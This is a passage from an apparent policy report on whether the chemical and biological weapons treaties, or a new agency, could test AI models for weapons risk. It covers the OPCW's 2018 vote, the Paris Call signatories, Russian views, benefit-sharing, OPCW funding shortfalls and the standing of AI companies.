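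Members of these treaties have consented to less than the membership numbers suggest. CWC members agreed to ban chemical weapons and let inspectors into chemical sites, and BWC members agreed to ban biological weapons, without inspections. Neither group agreed to let anyone examine AI models, so using either treaty to test them would require new consent, roughly as creating a new agency would. The treaties' advantage is that their members already meet regularly and can decide to do more, as OPCW members did in 2018 over strong objections.

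### The 2018 vote in The Hague

After the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism closed in November 2017, no international inspectors had the job of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. About a third of the OPCW's members asked for a special session of its Conference, which met in June 2018, three months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

Under the CWC, the Conference first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to allow more talks, and then two-thirds of the members voting can decide. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, describes one such vote, on a proposal by Britain and 30 other countries that the OPCW should identify the attackers in Syria. Opponents put forward five amendments and lost the vote on each. The proposal then passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

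Abstentions don't count, so 77 per cent of the votes were in favour, well above two-thirds. But the 82 countries in favour were only about 42 per cent of the membership, because some 60 members did not take part. China, India, Russia and South Africa all voted against, and China and India alone had more people than those 82 countries combined. The vote followed the rules, but it is hard to argue that it represented most of the world.

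Russia argued that only the UN Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and that assigning blame is part of that power. The OPCW's decision itself, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), recalls that the Council bears primary responsibility for international peace. Iran argued that the CWC gave the OPCW's staff no right to assign blame, and opponents said that granting this power required a formal amendment. Supporters thought the CWC already allowed it. The dispute again concerned the principle of speciality, but this time the members settled it by voting, and no court reviewed the result.

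The dispute spread to the rest of the OPCW's work. Russia's envoy questioned the organisation's future, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*. In October 2018 the 2019 budget won 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The full Conference passed it in November by 99 to 27. The CWC's review conference that month ended without an agreed final document. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reports in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* that Syria would not accept any reference to the Mechanism's findings.

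The OPCW still used its new power. Its investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017 and another in February 2018. In 2021 members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The Trench's *OPCW* records that only 12 countries voted against the budget later that year. These votes were on different questions, but they suggest that the opposition had shrunk.

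The OPCW's power to identify attackers is also narrower than people often assume. In the *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, explained that the 2018 decision ordered its staff to identify attackers only in Syria. The decision's broader paragraph on chemical attacks everywhere stated a principle but created no team. Arias said that authority to assign blame in any member state had been "out of the question" in 2018. Members would have to decide on other countries case by case, although the OPCW can help a government that asks for support with its own investigation.

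A majority of OPCW members could use the same procedure to let the organisation judge the results of AI tests. This would probably be less divisive than the Syrian decision, because judging a model doesn't involve accusing a government of killing anyone. Supporters should still define the task narrowly and expect opponents to contest it again when members vote on the budget. An OPCW vote also could not force a company or its government to hand over an unreleased model.

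### Consensus at the Biological Weapons Convention

The rules of BWC review conferences allow a vote as a last resort, but in practice members decide substantive matters by consensus. China, India and Russia voted against the 2018 decision at the OPCW, and any one of them could have blocked a similar decision at the BWC.

Consensus among the 189 members is hard to reach. If each member had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, it would almost certainly pass. The real odds of consensus are better because countries follow each other's lead, but they get worse when a proposal divides the major powers.

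Consensus makes an agreement harder to attack, because it protects small countries as much as large ones and no government can later complain that others outvoted it. If BWC members approved a threshold for dangerous AI models by consensus, it would have a stronger claim to global legitimacy than anything the OPCW decided by 82 votes. The recent working group disputes suggest that such approval would be hard to get.

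### A small agency with the main AI powers

An AI agency with 150 member states, but without the United States or China, would have a much stronger claim to consent and representation than one with only the United States, China, Britain and France. But the four-member agency could test most of the leading models before release. It would also protect people in countries that never joined, because attackers everywhere use the same few families of models.

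The Australia Group shows both the appeal and the drawback of this approach. Fifteen countries began coordinating their export controls in 1985, after Iraq had bought materials for chemical weapons from ordinary suppliers. The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. It has influence because its members make much of the equipment a weapons programme would want to buy. But Iran and other developing countries have complained for decades that it restricts lawful trade and that outsiders have no say in its control lists. A small AI agency would face the same complaint, which would be more justified if its members' own companies benefited from the rules.

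An international AI agency could reduce the problem of legitimacy by admitting any state that accepts its standards and by allocating seats as the OPCW does. The OPCW's Executive Council divides its 41 seats among five regions and reserves 16 of them for the countries with the most significant chemical industries in each region. A similar council for AI would give the United States and China secure seats without giving them full control.

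An agency with few member countries would still control only part of the risk. It could not make a DNA supplier in a non-member country screen its orders, or stop a university there from publishing a biodesign tool.

### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also called the Paris Declaration, is a recent test of whether a small group can bring the right members together. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories. The list Government.nl published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatures, according to the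 Canadian page.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion anyway.

Among the better-known developers, only Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada clearly signed the declaration alongside their home governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States did not, and the declaration leaves oversight to national authorities. Google did not sign, although Britain, where its AI laboratory Google DeepMind has its headquarters, did.

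The text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs between official websites. The Élysée and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version omits it. The omission matters because any international AI agency would exist largely to verify what companies and governments tell it.

The declaration is a political promise, so it provides no legal consent. It also creates no institution that could show results, and Sierra Leone is the only African country on either list. Its value is probably as a draft for a wider agreement. Britain wants to take international AI rules to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the African Union, so agreement there would mean much more.

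### Russian views

Russian specialists have mostly doubted that an IAEA for AI could work. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy, thinks such an agency is unlikely. He also told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because advanced projects are secret, the technology has a huge number of users, and people can easily build it into other systems. The futurologist Evgeny Kuznetsov told the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty in September 2026 that international control of AI would need a new system of regulation instead of the IAEA model. Vladimir Leshchenko, an AI specialist, was more optimistic and told RT that a mechanism for regulating AI development does exist. These are individual opinions, not government policy.

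Kozyulin's objection is strong against a total ban but weaker against testing before release. A tester would have to confirm that the company released the same model it had submitted, which is a much smaller job than tracking every user.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was against global control over AI. His opposition is awkward for those who cite the IAEA as a model, because he knows better than most people what international inspectors can do.

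Governments' behaviour in negotiations is better evidence of what they will consent to than interviews are. In October Lenta.ru relayed a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The two countries also had several provisions on human control removed from the text. Civilian AI models are a different subject, but a state that resists binding rules for military AI may worry that inspectors of civilian models will move on to military ones.

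Russia can block decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention and veto enforcement in the UN Security Council, but nobody needs its consent to test American and Chinese AI models. A plan that depends on the convention therefore gives Russia more influence than an independent AI agency would.

### What countries get in return

Under both weapons treaties, members give up a weapon and accept some restrictions in exchange for the other members' promise to share peaceful technology. Article X of the BWC contains this promise for biology, and Article XI of the CWC contains it for chemistry. Article XI adds that members should not keep trade restrictions that hold back peaceful chemical work.

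The OPCW funds the technical help that members are promised in return for accepting its rules. Since 2000 it has brought chemists and engineers, mainly from developing countries, to Europe for several weeks of training that includes a placement in the chemical industry. In 2023 it opened a laboratory and training centre near The Hague, which the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* praised as "tangible proof" of Arias's work. For a member with little chemical industry and no great fear of a chemical attack, this help may be the most visible benefit of belonging. The BWC includes a similar promise, but there is almost no money to fulfil it.

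An AI agency would find it harder to offer states an attractive deal. Most countries have no company that trains advanced models, so joining would require little of them at first. The drawback would come later, if the agency persuaded developers to restrict biodesign tools that local scientists had been using for free. Access to ordinary AI would be a weak incentive to join, since anyone can already download a good model, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization also promises shared access.

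The agency could offer several things that are still scarce:

- Access to restricted tools. A scientist in any member country who passed a background check could use them through a secure server.
- Computing time for medical and agricultural research.
- Testing and legal advice for governments that have no AI specialists of their own.
- Free DNA screening software, help with detecting outbreaks, and early warnings about dangerous models.

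Access to restricted tools is the most important of these, because it would compensate the people the restrictions hurt. It would also give the agency an answer to complaints under Article X. The checks would have to be fair, since scientists in Iran or Cuba would not trust a process run by the United States.

Shared technology can be diverted to weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A server that records its users' activity carries less of this risk than a reactor, because the agency can cut off a user who seems to be planning to misuse it.

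### The OPCW's money problems

An organisation whose legitimacy rests on results needs funding to achieve them, and in late 2026 the OPCW was running out of money. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that the organisation was in a "precarious situation" and was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The shortfall of about €21 million is nearly two-thirds of what the OPCW had planned to spend on verification. Most of the shortfall was money the United States had not paid.

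Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that the OPCW might stop operations from 1 January to avoid taking on commitments it couldn't pay for. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had said the two agencies affected by American funding limits directly advanced US national security.

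Meanwhile, the OPCW has more work to do. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and Koblentz describes how its successor has cooperated with inspectors in clearing up his chemical weapons programme. Dallafior visited Damascus in October. The OPCW may now have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, even though the new government wants them destroyed.

A government can evidently support a treaty while underfunding the organisation that carries it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote only once its unpaid dues reach two full years' contributions. That is a slow penalty when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to pay salaries every month. This weakens the case for deferring to the OPCW on chemical weapons risks from AI, at least for now. Its members could give it new AI duties, but someone would have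 to pay for them, and its work in Syria should probably come first.

An AI agency would be vulnerable to the same treatment. The United States opposes global governance of AI, so an agency that relied on American dues could lose much of its budget whenever it criticised an American model.

### The standing of AI companies

States ratify treaties, but companies hold the models, the records of how people use them and most of the test data. An agency would depend on their cooperation every day, so its founders would have to decide how much say to give them. International organisations have tried several arrangements:

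- At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately.
- The International Telecommunication Union lets companies pay dues and take part in technical work, but only governments vote on its treaties.
- The OPCW lets non-governmental organisations speak at some meetings. Three did so at the special session in 2018, according to the OPCW's report of it. In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) called on the organisation to act early against threats from AI.

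Giving companies a vote works at the International Labour Organization partly because workers also vote and usually want something different. An AI agency would have no obvious equivalent group to balance the companies' votes. A developer with a vote on danger thresholds could try to set them at levels that its own models pass and a rival's do not.

Chief executives signed the Paris Call alongside presidents and prime ministers. In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That loose wording may have been necessary to get the executives to sign, though governments often write this way even when no companies are involved.

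The agency would do better to treat companies as regulated parties with clear rights. They should see a finding before the agency sends it out, and be able to correct factual errors and ask for a second test. In return, they would have to hand over the model, their own test results and reports of serious incidents. They would have no vote on thresholds or findings.

Companies would also need protection for their secrets. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy head calls confidentiality rules essential because OPCW verification is so intrusive. But the Confidentiality Commission hears disputes between the OPCW and its member states, so a chemical company that suspects a leak has to persuade its government to complain. An AI company could lose billions if someone stole an unreleased model, so the agency should let AI companies complain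 directly.

The agency could also charge AI developers a fee for each test. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income by charging drug companies for its work. Fees would make the AI agency less dependent on governments that don't pay. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a boycott by one or two of them could hurt the agency as badly as American arrears have hurt the OPCW. National law should therefore make the fees compulsory.

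University groups, which build most of the published biodesign tools, should pay nothing and still have a hearing.
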